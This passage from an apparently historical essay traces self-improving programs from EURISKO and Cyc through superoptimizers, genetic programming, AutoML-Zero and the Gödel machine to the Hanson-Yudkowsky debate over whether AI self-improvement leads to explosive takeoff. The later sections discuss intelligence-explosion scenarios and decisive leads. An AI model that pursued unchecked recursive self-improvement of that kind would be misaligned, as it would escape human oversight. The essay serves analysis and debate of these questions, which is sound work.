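By 1987 Lenat had come to blame a lack of common knowledge. In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, Lenat and Feigenbaum argue that people deal with unfamiliar problems by drawing analogies with distant subjects, which requires knowing about many subjects. Lenat (1989) adds in *When Will Machines Learn?* that EURISKO knew only a tiny fraction of what a six-year-old knows. In his earlier talk, he had pointed out that nine known things allow only 36 pairs to compare, few of them likely to be useful, while a million allow about 500 billion. But most of the extra pairs would be useless too, and the program would still need a way to find the good ones.

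Lenat had already started Cyc, a project to enter common knowledge by hand, in 1984. In 1989 it had about half a million entries. He expected it to have a hundred times as many by the end of 1994 and to begin learning mostly on its own then. According to *Obituary for Cyc* (Liu, 2025), the project took $200 million and 2,000 person-years and eventually reached about 30 million assertions, but the breakthrough never came. This counts against Lenat's second explanation but does not refute it, because Cyc remained smaller than planned and differed from EURISKO in far more than the amount of knowledge it contained.

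### Doubts about what AM did

Both explanations assume that AM worked roughly as Lenat had described. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) found AM's techniques "somewhat obscure" despite its impressive performance, and used it to illustrate the problem with building large programs whose theoretical content is unclear. In a draft reply, Lenat accepted many of their corrections. He explained, for instance, that the 243 published heuristics corresponded to about 150 in the code, some of them very large. Lenat and Brown also acknowledged that apparently simple operations, such as testing whether two concepts were similar, contained considerable mathematical knowledge. It was therefore hard to tell how much of AM's success came from the heuristics Lenat had emphasised.

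Lenat's colleague Bobrow (1981) had made a similar complaint in *Your Paper on Heuristics*, telling him that a draft contained so much "advertising" that it obscured the results.

Dietterich (1987), in *Lenat's AM program*, objected that nobody had tested any of Lenat's explanations. He suspected that AM's methods of combining concepts produced so many interesting results that almost any search would have found some. If so, the heuristics saved only a moderate amount of work, and representation hardly mattered, because AM rarely used the edits that depended on it. At Carnegie Mellon, Weimin Shen had applied a set of such methods by brute force and rediscovered addition, multiplication, square roots and logarithms without editing any definitions. This is good evidence that simple search can find many of AM's results. It is weaker evidence about EURISKO, whose other subjects may have had far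 fewer interesting ideas that were easy to find.

The EURISKO work includes one relevant comparison, a simulation of biological evolution in which animals hardly improved when mutations were random but improved quickly when heuristics guided the mutations. This suggests that the heuristics helped, but Lenat gives no figures, and the comparison does not separate the heuristics that EURISKO discovered from those that people supplied. Separating them would require a fixed-improver control.

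Later writers cited AM and EURISKO as evidence that unlimited self-improvement is impossible, although Hall thought the two programs had come closer to it than others had.

### Reconstructions and the recovered code

For decades other researchers could not run such a comparison, because Lenat never published EURISKO's source code. Ken Haase at MIT wrote a program, Cyrano, based on EURISKO's ideas. It started from operations on sets and arrived at numbers and operations on them, much as AM had. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, observed that AM had seemed to bring super-intelligent machines close, but that no generation of automated super-mathematicians had followed.

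Lenat later said that he had kept no copy of either program. *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* describes how a programmer found both in November 2023 by searching for file names Lenat had mentioned in his thesis. They were in SAILDART, an archive of files from Stanford's AI laboratory, where a password had protected them until Lenat's death. Another programmer, seveno4, then ran EURISKO in a modern version of Lenat's programming environment "with almost no changes". seveno4's *EURISKO* provides the code and instructions for running it.

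The recovered code may not be the version behind all the published results. Lenat kept developing EURISKO on a computer at Xerox, and that version is probably lost. Someone could still run the missing control experiment on the surviving program, for the abilities it has, by comparing its results when it can edit its heuristics with its results when it can't. In both cases, nobody would remove the bad heuristics, as Lenat did each morning.

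## Genetic search for programs and for better search methods (1987 to 2020)

EURISKO's heuristics contained knowledge about which edits were worth trying. A search for better programs can instead rely on scores alone. The simplest search tries every program in order of length.

### Trying every program

Massalin's *Superoptimizer* (1987) described a tool that looks for the shortest version of a machine-code program. Given a short program, it generates every program of one instruction, then every program of two, and so on, until one gives the same results as the original. Since it has already tried everything shorter, no shorter program can do the job with the same set of instructions.

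One example was a function that returns 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative number and 0 for zero. A C compiler of the time used nine instructions, and clever programmers could do it in six. The superoptimizer found a version with four, which uses the carry flag instead of comparisons. The carry flag is a single bit in which the processor records overflow from its last sum. The version also uses a spare register, R, whose starting value doesn't matter.

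| Instruction | x = −5 | x = 0 | x = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double x, which moves its sign bit into the carry flag | carry = 1 | carry = 0 | carry = 0 |
| Subtract R and the carry flag from R | R = −1 | R = 0 | R = 0 |
| Negate the doubled x, which sets the carry flag unless x was 0 | carry = 1 | carry = 0 | carry = 1 |
| Add R and the carry flag to R | R = −1 | R = 0 | R = 1 |

The time such a search takes grows very quickly with program length. With 20 instructions to choose from, there are 20^n programs of length n. Massalin's tool could test 50,000 programs a second, so testing every four-instruction program would take about three seconds, and every eight-instruction program about six days. Twelve instructions would take about 2,600 years. Massalin reached 12 instructions in several hours by using only some of the processor's instructions and skipping any sequence that a shorter one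 could replace.

Much of the speed came from using a weaker test of correctness. The first version proved that two programs were equivalent by deriving a logical formula for each and comparing the formulas, but it could test only about 40 programs a second. Massalin switched to running each candidate on test inputs, starting with a few chosen to expose mistakes quickly. For the sign function, the inputs were −1000, 0 and 456, then every number from −1024 to 1024. A wrong program could still pass, so Massalin checked the successful ones by hand, and had not yet found an incorrect one.

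A superoptimizer would gain little from speeding itself up. If it chooses from 20 instructions at each position, it has to run 20 times as fast to search sequences one instruction longer in the same time, so doubling its speed adds less than a quarter of an instruction. Its discoveries are more useful to other tools, because a compiler can store a short sequence as a rule and apply it to every program it translates. Granlund and Kenner (1992), in *Eliminating Branches using a Superoptimizer and the GNU C Compiler*, used a superoptimizer with GCC to replace code that contained jumps.

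### Breeding programs

Exhaustive search treats all wrong programs alike, even those that are nearly right. Genetic programming makes use of partial success. Researchers developed it in the 1980s, and a typical run goes as follows:

1. Generate a population of random programs.
2. Run each program on a set of test inputs and score its answers.
3. Select each parent by picking a few programs at random and taking the one with the best score.
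4. Make children by crossover, which puts a piece of one parent into another, or by mutation, which changes a piece at random.
5. Put the children into the population in place of other programs, and go back to step 2.

These operations imitate biological ones, and *A Genetic Programming Tutorial* adds the duplication and deletion of genes. (In AlphaEvolve, a system from 2025, language models propose the changes instead.)

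Suppose the task is to find a formula for the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to n. The score is the total error for n = 1 to 5, so lower is better. One parent is n × (n − 3), with an error of 25, and the other is (n + 1)/2 + 4, with an error of 18. Crossover can replace the n − 3 in the first parent with the (n + 1)/2 from the second. The child is n × (n + 1)/2, which is always right. Most crossovers between these parents would give something useless. Because the method has no way of identifying in advance which pieces belong together, it makes many children and selects among them by score.

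Genetic search works if a series of small changes that each improve the score leads to a good program. If only the finished program scores better than the rest, the search has nothing to guide it and does about as well as guessing. In *How computers are learning to code*, Woodward and Langdon mention the criticism that genetic programming can't even produce the kind of program expected of a first-year undergraduate.

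### Evolving the search itself

In genetic programming, the improver consists largely of mutation and crossover procedures, called operators. People normally write these operators, but they are programs too, so genetic programming can also search for better ones.

Schmidhuber's diploma thesis, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning* (1987), drew partly on EURISKO and proposed several levels of evolution. The first level improves solutions, the second improves the operators used by the first, the third improves the operators used by the second, and so on. Schmidhuber (2020), in *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn (1987-)*, calls this meta-evolution.

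Each extra level takes far more computation, because the obvious way to score an operator is to run a search with it. If one search takes 10,000 program runs, testing 10,000 operators takes 100 million runs, and testing 10,000 ways of improving operators takes a trillion. Someone also has to write the operators for the highest level, however many levels there are.

The thesis proposed to avoid this by applying strategies to themselves, so that they would improve both solutions and each other. Schmidhuber wrote a small language that could refer to itself and extend itself, and put it under evolutionary pressure. Schmidhuber reported that the results showed no concrete cases of self-reference, and that the available computers were clearly too limited to make it likely.

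Later researchers on meta-genetic programming mostly evolved operators separately from solutions, sometimes selecting them by different rules. People still had to design the higher level. *Self-Referential Meta Learning* also describes this dependence on human design in systems that search for learning algorithms.

In 1994 Schmidhuber tried a different approach, a single program that changes its own learning procedure as it runs. From time to time, a method called the success-story algorithm reviews the changes and undoes any that were not followed by a higher rate of reward. An early change can therefore survive because it made later ones more useful. Schmidhuber reports that such programs solved a complex task in which they could observe only part of their environment. The program influenced when the reviews happened, but a person wrote the rule for undoing changes.

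### Programs that make their own offspring

Lee Spector, a computer scientist at Hampshire College, put the variation operators inside the evolving programs. In autoconstructive evolution, each program contains an attempt at the problem and the code that makes its offspring. Children can inherit changes to this code, so the methods of variation can evolve along with the solutions. In his talk *Towards practical autoconstructive evolution* (2010), Spector argued that researchers had "very little clue" about the best way to generate offspring, whereas natural methods of reproduction had evolved.

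An early system, Pushpop, could find simple formulas such as 5x² + x − 2, but not much more. *Evolution Evolves with Autoconstruction* (Spector, McPhee and colleagues, 2016) introduced a stronger system, AutoDoG. Its programs are written in Push, a language in which an instruction that lacks the data it needs does nothing, so random changes don't cause crashes. To make a child, AutoDoG selects two parent programs, loads the code of both into memory and runs one. That parent can copy, delete, duplicate or randomise pieces of the code, and the result is the child.

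A fairly good program that copied itself exactly would soon fill the population with identical programs, and evolution would stop. AutoDoG therefore makes every new program produce several trial children, with itself as both parents. The trial children must differ from the program and from each other, and they must not all differ from the program by the same amount. If a program fails this test, AutoDoG tries a random program in its place.

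Spector and colleagues tested AutoDoG on an introductory programming exercise that involves replacing the spaces in a text with line breaks and counting the remaining characters. AutoDoG solved it in 5–10% of runs. The exercise was harder than anything earlier autoconstructive systems had solved, but the best genetic programming with hand-written operators solved it about half the time.

The methods of variation clearly changed during a run. In one successful run, half the children differed from their parents by fewer than 20 edits, while a few differed by more than 2,000. One group of programs kept shortening its children until the line died out. It is less clear that the methods improved. The program that solved the problem descended from a random program that AutoDoG had added in generation 91, after another program failed the test for variation. The descendants of a random newcomer could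 therefore overcome whatever advantage the population had gained in 90 generations, although they may have picked up useful code by mating with the others. This was only one run. A better test would compare how well the code for making offspring from early and late in a run does on a new problem.

The results were probably weak partly because selection rewards good reproductive code only indirectly. A program becomes a parent by doing well on the problem, whereas better code for making offspring helps in later generations, if its descendants survive that long. Avida, a simulated world of self-copying programs, provides some further evidence. Its programs could contain their own methods of varying their offspring, but as of 2016 these rarely appeared, and nobody had seen them contribute significantly to evolution.

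AutoDoG's designers also chose the language, the instructions for editing code, the rule for selecting parents, the test for variation and the main loop themselves. They did not know which of these choices had made it work better than its predecessors.

### Genetic improvement of working software

Genetic programming is easier when it starts with a working program. This approach, called genetic improvement, edits existing source code, for instance by deleting, copying or swapping lines, and tests the result. Woodward and Langdon give an early example from 2009, when a system built at two American universities fixed 55 of 105 bugs in software including a media player and a Tetris game.

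The standard example is Bowtie2, a program of more than 50,000 lines that biologists use to match short DNA sequences to a reference genome. William Langdon and Mark Harman evolved a population of patches, each a set of edits to Bowtie2's source code. In *Optimising Existing Software with Genetic Programming*, they report a version that ran 70 times as fast on average and found slightly better matches.

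The factor of 70 applies to the task on which the patches evolved, matching 36-letter sequences from one type of scanner. Langdon tried the patch on eight other benchmarks, with sequences of 100 to 400 letters, in *Performance of genetic programming optimised Bowtie2 on genome comparison and analytic testing* (2015). The average speedup was 27%, and accuracy fell by up to 2.5 percentage points on the longer sequences. So most of the original gain came from fitting Bowtie2 to one kind of data. A program specialiser also fits a program to one kind of data, but it guarantees that the answers stay the same.

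The patch changed only seven lines, and the search took about a day of processor time. Over the next two and a half years, Bowtie2's developers made more than 700 changes, which happened to include three of the seven. Langdon added the other four to the new version, which made it between 23% and about 45% faster on the same benchmarks. The search had therefore found useful changes that experienced developers had missed, though the developers had also made Bowtie2 more accurate, which the patch had not done.

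A faster Bowtie2 also takes less time to test, so a second search could try more patches in a day, but it would choose them no better than the first search did.

Langdon's other experiments point to a difficulty for any search that relies on blind edits, because changes deep inside nested code often have no visible effect. For example, if a program adds 3 to x and then takes the smaller of the result and 10, changing the 3 to a 4 makes no difference when x is 20. A large program may have many such steps between an edit and the output. If each step passed on a change three-quarters of the time, a change ten levels down would reach the output only about 6% of the time. An edit that affects neither the output nor the speed leaves the score unchanged, so the score can't be used to judge whether the edit was a step in the right direction. The same robustness also helps make genetic improvement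 possible, since many random edits leave a program working.

More recently, researchers have applied genetic improvement to running software. In *Self-Designing Software*, Porter, Rainford and Rodrigues Filho record short sequences of function calls in a running system and replay them elsewhere to evolve faster versions of its components. The system can then swap in a new version without stopping.

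### Learning algorithms from basic operations

*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) used evolution to search for complete learning algorithms at Google. Unlike a faster Bowtie2, a better learning algorithm might improve how programs search for other programs, since an improver could use it to learn which edits are worth trying.

Each candidate has three parts. Setup gives the memory its initial values, Predict computes an answer, and Learn adjusts the memory after seeing the correct answer. The instructions come from a list of 65 operations, such as adding, multiplying and taking the larger of two numbers. The researchers wanted operations that people typically learn by the end of high school, and left out derivatives and anything specific to machine learning.

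Every program starts empty. The search repeatedly picks about ten programs at random, copies the best one and usually mutates the copy. A mutation can insert or remove an instruction, rewrite one of the three parts at random, or change an instruction's inputs, output or constants. The copy then replaces the oldest program in the population. The search omits crossover because it had not helped in early trials.

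Good programs are rare in this space. Even when the task was to fit a straight-line relationship and the researchers had narrowed the choice of instructions, only about one random program in 10 million matched a standard method. Evolution succeeded five times as often as random search on this task, and its advantage grew as the tasks became harder.

In one experiment, the search rediscovered backpropagation, the usual way of training neural networks, which calculates how each weight should change to reduce the error. Real and colleagues generated data with small random networks and scored programs on how well they predicted it. When all the data came from one network, the best program had that network's weights written into it. When the data came from 100 different networks, no single set of weights would work, and the search produced code that learned the weights by backpropagation. But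 the researchers had made the search easier by allowing only the operations that a two-layer network needs and fixing the length of each part of the program in advance.

They removed these restrictions for their main experiments, which ran on 10,000 processors at once. The programs learned to tell apart two types of object in small photographs. In 13 of the 20 experiments, the resulting algorithm beat a hand-designed two-layer network. In a final test, the best algorithm was 84.06% accurate, compared with 82.22% for a two-layer network given the same total computing time for tuning. It used several techniques researchers had already developed, including normalising the size of each update and combining the weights from every step of training.

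The result was a large advance on an empty program, but it was far behind the best image recognition of the time. The form of the programs limited what the search could find. They had no loops and handled one example at a time, so the search would have had to discover each layer of a deeper network separately. They also could not express convolution or batch normalisation, which were crucial to leading image-recognition systems. To go further, someone would have had to redesign the space of programs.

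Real and colleagues cite Lenat's and Schmidhuber's work on programs that improve themselves, but say they dropped the requirement of self-improvement. The algorithms they evolved classified images and didn't change the code that mutated and selected them. The search became faster only when the researchers improved it. For example, they made it four times as fast by adding a check for algorithms that behaved identically.

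### The Gödel machine

All these systems keep a change because it did well in tests. The success-story algorithm also relied on evidence from experience, and Schmidhuber writes that the algorithm's lack of any optimality guarantee motivated the Gödel machine. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) requires a proof that each rewrite is useful before the machine makes it.

The machine starts with a program for dealing with its environment, which need not be very good, and a program that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe the hardware, the initial software, whatever its designers know about the environment, and a measure of success called utility. A typical choice is the expected total reward from the present time, t, until the end of the machine's life, T:

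u = E[r(t) + r(t + 1) + … + r(T)]

The proof searcher looks for a rewrite together with a proof that

u(switch to the rewrite now) > u(keep the present software and go on searching)

If it finds one and there is still time to act on it, the machine makes the switch. The rewrite may replace any part of the software, including the proof searcher.

The utility of continuing to search includes the value of any rewrite the machine might find later. Suppose one rewrite would add 100 units of reward but prevent the machine from making another, worth 150, that it would otherwise soon find. Waiting would then be better, so the machine could not prove that it should switch, provided its axioms are consistent. Schmidhuber therefore calls any rewrite that meets the condition "globally optimal", meaning that switching is better than waiting, not that the new software is the best possible. The result is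 only as reliable as the axioms.

The condition also means that the machine doesn't need a higher level to improve its methods of improvement. A new proof searcher will affect all later rewrites, so a proof that switching to it increases total reward has to take those rewrites into account.

Some proofs might be easy. Schmidhuber's example is a rewrite that doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher and takes negligible time to carry out. The machine could show that this was worthwhile without calculating how much reward it would bring, but optimising compilers already make this kind of change.

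A new way of learning from experience could be much more valuable, but its benefits depend on data that the machine has not yet seen. Even researchers often can't explain such methods. When AutoML-Zero had to evolve programs that distinguished ten types of object instead of two, the programs in 24 of 30 runs set the size of each update from the average of the weights. Real and colleagues showed that this was not chance, but did not know why it happened. A Gödel machine could adopt such a method only if it could prove from its axioms that the method would increase its expected reward.

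Löb's theorem may also be an obstacle, as it is for a compiler that relies on its own proofs, if the new software itself acts on proofs in the same formal system.

Finding the proof is a further problem. The initial searcher tries programs that write proofs, and gives longer programs a smaller share of the time. With 20 possible instructions, a program of n instructions gets about 1/20^n of the time. If a program of 12 instructions could write the required proof in one second, the searcher might need 20^12 seconds to get it, or about 130 million years. Schmidhuber shows that this method has the best possible order of complexity, but that measure ignores constant factors, and 20^12 is a constant here. The machine could reduce the factor by rewriting its proof searcher, but it would first have to find a proof using the slow one.

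Even with unlimited time, the machine would have to pass up any improvement that its axioms were too weak to prove useful. Schmidhuber replies that people can't do much either when no proof exists, but that seems wrong about how people improve software. Bowtie2's developers made hundreds of changes without proving that any of them would be useful, and so did the search that sped it up.

*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) traces current self-editing agents back to both meta-evolution and the Gödel machine. One of these agents, the Darwin Gödel Machine, rewrites its own code but relies on benchmark scores instead of proofs.

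## The dispute over whether improved tools lead to self-sustaining improvement (2007 to 2015)

By 2007, self-improving programs had been stalling for half a century, and many researchers had concluded that they always would. They used the term "bootstrap fallacy" for the belief that a machine could improve itself without limit. Hall weighed the arguments on both sides that year, and the dispute then continued mainly on blogs and forums.

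### The bootstrap fallacy

Hall asks whether there is a level of ability at which a program can go on improving itself without limit. He calls this universality, by analogy with computers. Above a low threshold of complexity, any computer can run any program, given enough time and memory. Human-level ability might not be enough for unlimited self-improvement, because people might build an AI only as capable as themselves, which could build another just as capable, and so on without any improvement.

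Much of the case against universality is empirical. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which launched AI as a field, listed self-improvement among its seven topics. In the following decades, programs that learned from experience couldn't learn outside an area chosen in advance, and more general programs "learned" only when people programmed them. Animals seem to have a ceiling too. Chimpanzees learn a great deal, but they will never build an AI as clever as a chimpanzee. This evidence covers only the minds and programs that have existed so far, all of which could have been below the threshold.

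The argument from inductive bias would apply to every possible learner. Many rules fit any limited set of data, so a learner needs a preference among them, which is its inductive bias. A program that considers only straight lines can learn one from two points but can never learn a curve, while a program that considers every possible curve needs far more data. So a learner fast enough to be useful must be narrow.

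On the other side, Hall points out that nobody had built a factory that could copy itself, yet living cells do, so past failures don't prove that a thing is impossible. Evolution is also a kind of search, and each new structure gives it more possibilities to search through. If it had behaved like Lenat's programs, it should have stalled at single-celled life. Since it didn't, something must keep the search manageable, and people might be able to reproduce that in software.

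Hall finds the example of science the most convincing. Any one scientist has a limited memory, a limited lifespan and fixed habits of thought, but science as a whole has repeatedly replaced its basic ideas. Individuals often have the wrong bias for a problem, but a community can try many biases until one fits. Hall concludes that universality is possible and that the scientific community has it, though individual people may fall just short. Self-improvement without limit would therefore need a whole community of AIs, each about as able as a research scientist, and Hall expects this to make any takeoff slower than others had feared.

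The weak point in the argument is the claim that science has no upper limit. Science has grown partly by adding people, money and instruments, so its record doesn't show what a community of fixed size could do. An experiment could test the community's role by giving the same total computing time to one agent and to a group of agents with different biases, then checking whether the group keeps improving after the single agent stalls.

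Hall also expected the first human-level AIs to be secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers, because automatic programming was so poorly developed. This was one of his reasons for not being alarmed, and it looks weak now that AI writes most of the code for Anthropic's AI systems.

### Hanson's tool company

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated self-improvement in a series of blog posts in late 2008, which they later published as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). ("Foom" is their word for a very fast rise in an AI's abilities.)

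Hanson began with ordinary tools, and said that tool A aids tool B if people use A when they improve B. These relations can form loops, as when A aids B, B aids C, and C aids A. When a loop is short and the help is strong, its tools can improve together especially quickly, which Hanson called a storm of mutual improvement. Storms usually end soon, and by his count no more than three in human history were large and lasting enough to substantially change the world economy's growth rate.

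Hanson then imagined a company, UberTool, that spends millions on a set of tools that aid each other. It sells a few minor patents but keeps its main improvements to itself, until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. He asked what evidence could persuade an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working.

The computer scientist Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying to make tool improvement self-sustaining. In 1962 he proposed using computers to make tools that would help a team make better tools. In 1968 his team showed about a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. But *Friendly Teams* (Hanson, 2008) observes that these tools don't seem to have made the team radically more productive, even at improving its tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed.

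Hanson doubts that a few more big ideas would have helped Engelbart, even if he had travelled forward in time to see modern software. Most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of people who build and use them. A small team of people or AIs would struggle to supply them all itself.

Yudkowsky argued instead that Engelbart's tools helped with the visible part of the work, such as cutting and pasting text, but not with the thinking. Someone who overestimates tenfold how much of a writer's effort goes into handling the typewriter will expect a 20% gain and get 2%. He added that Engelbart's team took most of its technology from outside. If the team made only 1% of the progress it relied on, becoming 50% more productive would speed up that progress by 0.5%.

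Yudkowsky and Hanson both thought that the reinvestment ratio, k, had been low for Engelbart's team, but they disagreed about what could raise it. Yudkowsky thought that a program able to do the thinking itself would remove the bottleneck, while Hanson thought that a small group of such programs would still lack the contributions of everyone else. Engelbart's case can't settle this, because none of his tools could think, and because his team lost its funding, which makes it hard to tell how far it might have gone. A better test would record where the improvements to a set of tools come from. If nearly all of them come from outside the team even when AI does much of the team's work, that would support Hanson.

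Hanson and Yudkowsky also discussed how far ahead one competitor could get. Hanson expected larger leads where success depends on a few crucial design choices, and smaller ones where information leaks between competitors. Yudkowsky added another factor, "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its further work. Hanson replied that he wasn't sure he understood the term, and much of the later argument was about what it meant.

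### A compiler that stops at 25%

Yudkowsky used an optimising compiler to explain what he meant. An ordinary one that compiles itself soon reaches a fixed point, after which recompiling changes nothing. He also considered a compiler that, like the one Chlipala proposed, searches for optimisations until a time limit, so that a faster copy finds more of them.

Suppose that at its original speed, the compiler finds enough optimisations to make its code 20% faster, and that a compiler running s times as fast finds s times as much. If each version compiles the original source code, the speeds are:

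s₁ = 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.2
s₂ = 1 + 0.2 × 1.2 = 1.24
s₃ = 1 + 0.2 × 1.24 = 1.248

The total gain goes from 20% to 24% to 24.8%, and it never passes 25%. Each round adds a fifth of what the previous round added, so k is 0.2. For any k below 1, the final speed is:

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)

With k = 0.2 this gives 1.25. With k = 0.5 the compiler would end up twice as fast as it began, and with k = 0.9, ten times as fast. If k were exactly 1, every round would add the same amount, with no limit. Above 1, each round would add more than the last. (Physicists use the same letter for nuclear reactors, where k is the average number of further fissions that each fission causes.)

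Yudkowsky called it unrealistic to assume that twice the search finds twice the speedup. A compiler would normally find the best optimisations first, so k would fall from round to round. A single measurement of k is therefore a poor guide, because a system might start with k above 1 and still stall once it had used up the easy improvements. Measuring the gain over several successive rounds would show whether this was happening.

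Yudkowsky argued that EURISKO also had a k below 1, because it lacked "insight", the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of the bad options in a search.

### Growth that feeds on itself

*Sustained Strong Recursion* (Yudkowsky, 2008) makes the argument again with money. Someone who earns $100,000 a year buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year, and spends the interest. After t years, this person has earned $100,500 × t instead of $100,000 × t, which is still a straight line. Suppose instead that someone with $100,000 in bonds at 5% puts 80% of the interest into more bonds. The holding then grows by 4% a year:

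y = 100,000 × e^(0.04t)

After 50 years it is worth about $739,000. Yudkowsky compares the one-off gain of a self-compiling compiler to the single bond.

In general, he describes adding recursion as replacing y = F(t), where y depends only on time, with dy/dt = F(y), where y's growth rate depends on its current value.

| Without recursion | With recursion | Result |
|---|---|---|
| y = A (constant) | dy/dt = A | steady growth |
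| y = At | dy/dt = Ay | exponential growth |
| y = e^t | dy/dt = e^y | y becomes infinite in a finite time |

But F gives an amount in the first equation and a rate in the second. The replacement is justified only if the amount already achieved sets the speed of further progress in that way, which the algebra can't show.

Yudkowsky gave an example where it would. Imagine that computer researchers are themselves software, running on the chips they design. Let y be the total research time they have experienced, and R(y) the speed of the chips that this much research produces. The chips' speed sets how fast the researchers experience time, so dy/dt = R(y). If chip speed doubles with every 18 months of research, the first doubling takes 18 months. The researchers now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes 9 months, then 4.5, and so on. The total is:

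18 + 9 + 4.5 + … = 36 months

After 36 months, the chips would be infinitely fast. Yudkowsky noted that physics forbids this and that he meant the scenario only to show how much it matters whether researchers run on computers or merely use them.

Yudkowsky proposed a thought experiment in which Intel's engineers in 2008 had to work with computers from 1998, or could use sealed computers from 2018 without learning how they worked. If faster computers were the main cause of further progress, the rate of progress should change enormously. He guessed that the doubling time would only move from 18 months to 17 or 19.

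A commenter called Jed, who had worked at Intel, thought this was wrong. Engineers simulate a chip to find the slowest paths through its circuits, and the quality of the simulation usually depends on the computing power available. Jed estimated that with computers from ten years in the future, Intel could design chips hundreds of times as fast. However, much of the work of developing the manufacturing process requires physical experiments, and the process limits how many transistors fit on a chip, so the overall effect on chip progress remained unclear. Yudkowsky replied that he had not known how heavily Intel depended on simulations.

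This kind of test is still the most useful idea in the exchange. It changes the tool and keeps everything else the same, much as a fixed-improver control does, to measure how strongly the tool feeds back into its own improvement.

### Hanson's objections to "recursion"

In the comments, Hanson said that "recursive" could mean two things. If it meant that growth accelerates, nobody yet knew which systems were recursive. If it meant that several factors each help the next one in a loop, nobody knew whether growth would accelerate, because some such loops produce no acceleration. He also found Yudkowsky's model extremely stark because it left out factors that even the simplest standard models of economic growth include.

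Yudkowsky answered that recursion was a difference between two versions of a system, not a property that one system has or lacks. This clarifies the term but doesn't show how large the difference will be for AI.

Hanson also asked why only changes to a mind's own design should count. Many innovations, he said, had let people deliberately improve things they couldn't improve before, and so helped everything else to grow. Yet the overall growth rate had very rarely changed. Yudkowsky replied that human brains had stayed almost the same throughout, so history contained no example of a mind rewriting the algorithms it thinks with. If he is right, past growth rates are little guide to how such a system would develop, so they can't support his own forecast either.

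He had forecast that an AI rewriting itself would either stall or improve extremely fast. He thought progress at a speed people could follow was very unlikely, because it would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. But simple exponential growth can be slow or fast, with no sharp threshold between them. If dy/dt = my, then y doubles every 0.69/m years, and m can be any positive number.

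A calculation from 2013 shows how slow the growth could be. Suppose AI researchers take 80 years to build an AI as capable as their entire field. Each year, the AI then adds one year's worth of research to the existing 80 years' worth, an increase of 1.25%. If its ability is proportional to the total and its hardware stays the same, its ability will take about 55 years to double. Faster hardware would shorten this, as would a few discoveries worth more than an average year's research. Researchers could try to measure m, but neither side had done so.

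### Tyler's view that the loop already exists

Tim Tyler, a programmer who often joined in the comments, thought self-improvement had started long ago. His essay *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now* points out that nobody could design a modern processor without computers. People and machines design the next machines together, and machines gradually take over more of the work. Tyler considered it naive to expect them to take it over suddenly when they become clever enough.

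Programming is one of the essay's main examples. Refactoring tools rearrange code to make it easier to read and change, without altering what it does. Tyler, who had worked on such tools, said they made some tasks practical that programmers could hardly have done by hand. Similarly, compilers had automated writing machine instructions, and automatic tests had replaced some manual checking. In Tyler's view, a program's understanding of code builds up over decades from a vast number of small additions, rather than arriving all at once.

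Tyler later extended the argument to companies, which improve themselves over time and can replace workers one at a time as machines become able to do their jobs. Companies can also own property and sign contracts, which gives them an advantage over a self-improving program that starts with nothing. Tyler thought organisations with large stocks of secret software, such as Google or the US National Security Agency, were especially likely to grow explosively.

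Another commenter objected that people, not machines, were making the small additions to the refactoring tools, so the pace depended on people. This is a fair description of 2008, but Tyler expected the human share of the work to shrink, which leaves open how the pace would change as it did.

Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives a rough answer. If machines do a fraction *a* of the work in almost no time, and people do the rest at the same speed as before, the whole job becomes 1/(1 − *a*) times as fast. Automating half the work doubles the speed. Automating 90% makes the job 10 times as fast, and automating 99% makes it 100 times as fast. Going from 98% to 99% therefore doubles the speed, just as automating the first half did.

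So Tyler could be right that automation is gradual, and Yudkowsky could be right that the acceleration comes suddenly near the end. This depends on whether the last few tasks are about as easy to automate as the earlier ones and whether new tasks for people keep appearing. A software company could track both of these.

### Does each step cost a doubling?

*The Curve of Capability* (rwallace, 2010), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that equal steps in capability require repeated doublings of resources. rwallace once added half a megabyte of memory to a home computer, and later added 2,048 megabytes to a newer one. The second upgrade was about 4,000 times as large but gave about the same benefit, because each doubled the computer's memory. Chess programs gain roughly the same number of rating points each time their computing power doubles. Each generation of chips takes twice as much computing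 power to design as the last. So although computers help design computers, rwallace expects steady exponential progress and nothing faster.

Human evolution looks like an exception. Over five or six million years, brain size roughly tripled, and our ancestors went from a small niche to dominating the planet. The post attributes this to the uneven abilities of chimpanzees, which already had excellent vision, movement and social reasoning and lacked only symbolic thought. Adding it made the other abilities far more useful. Engineers work on every promising ability at once, so the author thinks AI is unlikely to have a similar gap.

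Yudkowsky objected that the post gave no evidence that this was the only such jump, and suggested that the ability to modify one's own code might produce another. He also thought the post ignored how better intelligence would affect the search for still better intelligence.

Other readers pointed to better algorithms. In 1977 the inventors of a new type of encryption challenged the public to find the two prime factors of a 129-digit number. An early estimate put the work at around 10^15 years. Even with faster computers it should have taken centuries, but new algorithms made it possible by 1994. The author answered that, by Amdahl's law, if a task is only 5% of a larger problem, doing it instantly makes the whole only about 5% faster. But sometimes the slow task is nearly the whole problem, as it was in this challenge.

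The rule is also somewhat ambiguous, because it depends on the unit of capability. Chess ratings, for example, are defined so that each extra 70 points multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.5. Equal steps in rating are therefore increasingly large steps in the odds.

In the comments, the author clarified that the curve is a straight line when both resources and capability are on a logarithmic scale. This means that capability is proportional to some power of resources, R^b. If a system uses its capability to produce more resources, each doubling of R takes 2^(1 − b) times as long as the one before:

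- If b = 0.5, each doubling takes 1.41 times as long, so growth slows down.
- If b = 1, every doubling takes the same time, so growth is exponential.
- If b = 2, each doubling takes half as long, so growth explodes.

A straight line therefore doesn't rule out an explosion. Whether one happens depends on the line's slope, which the memory upgrades and chess ratings don't measure for a system that improves itself.

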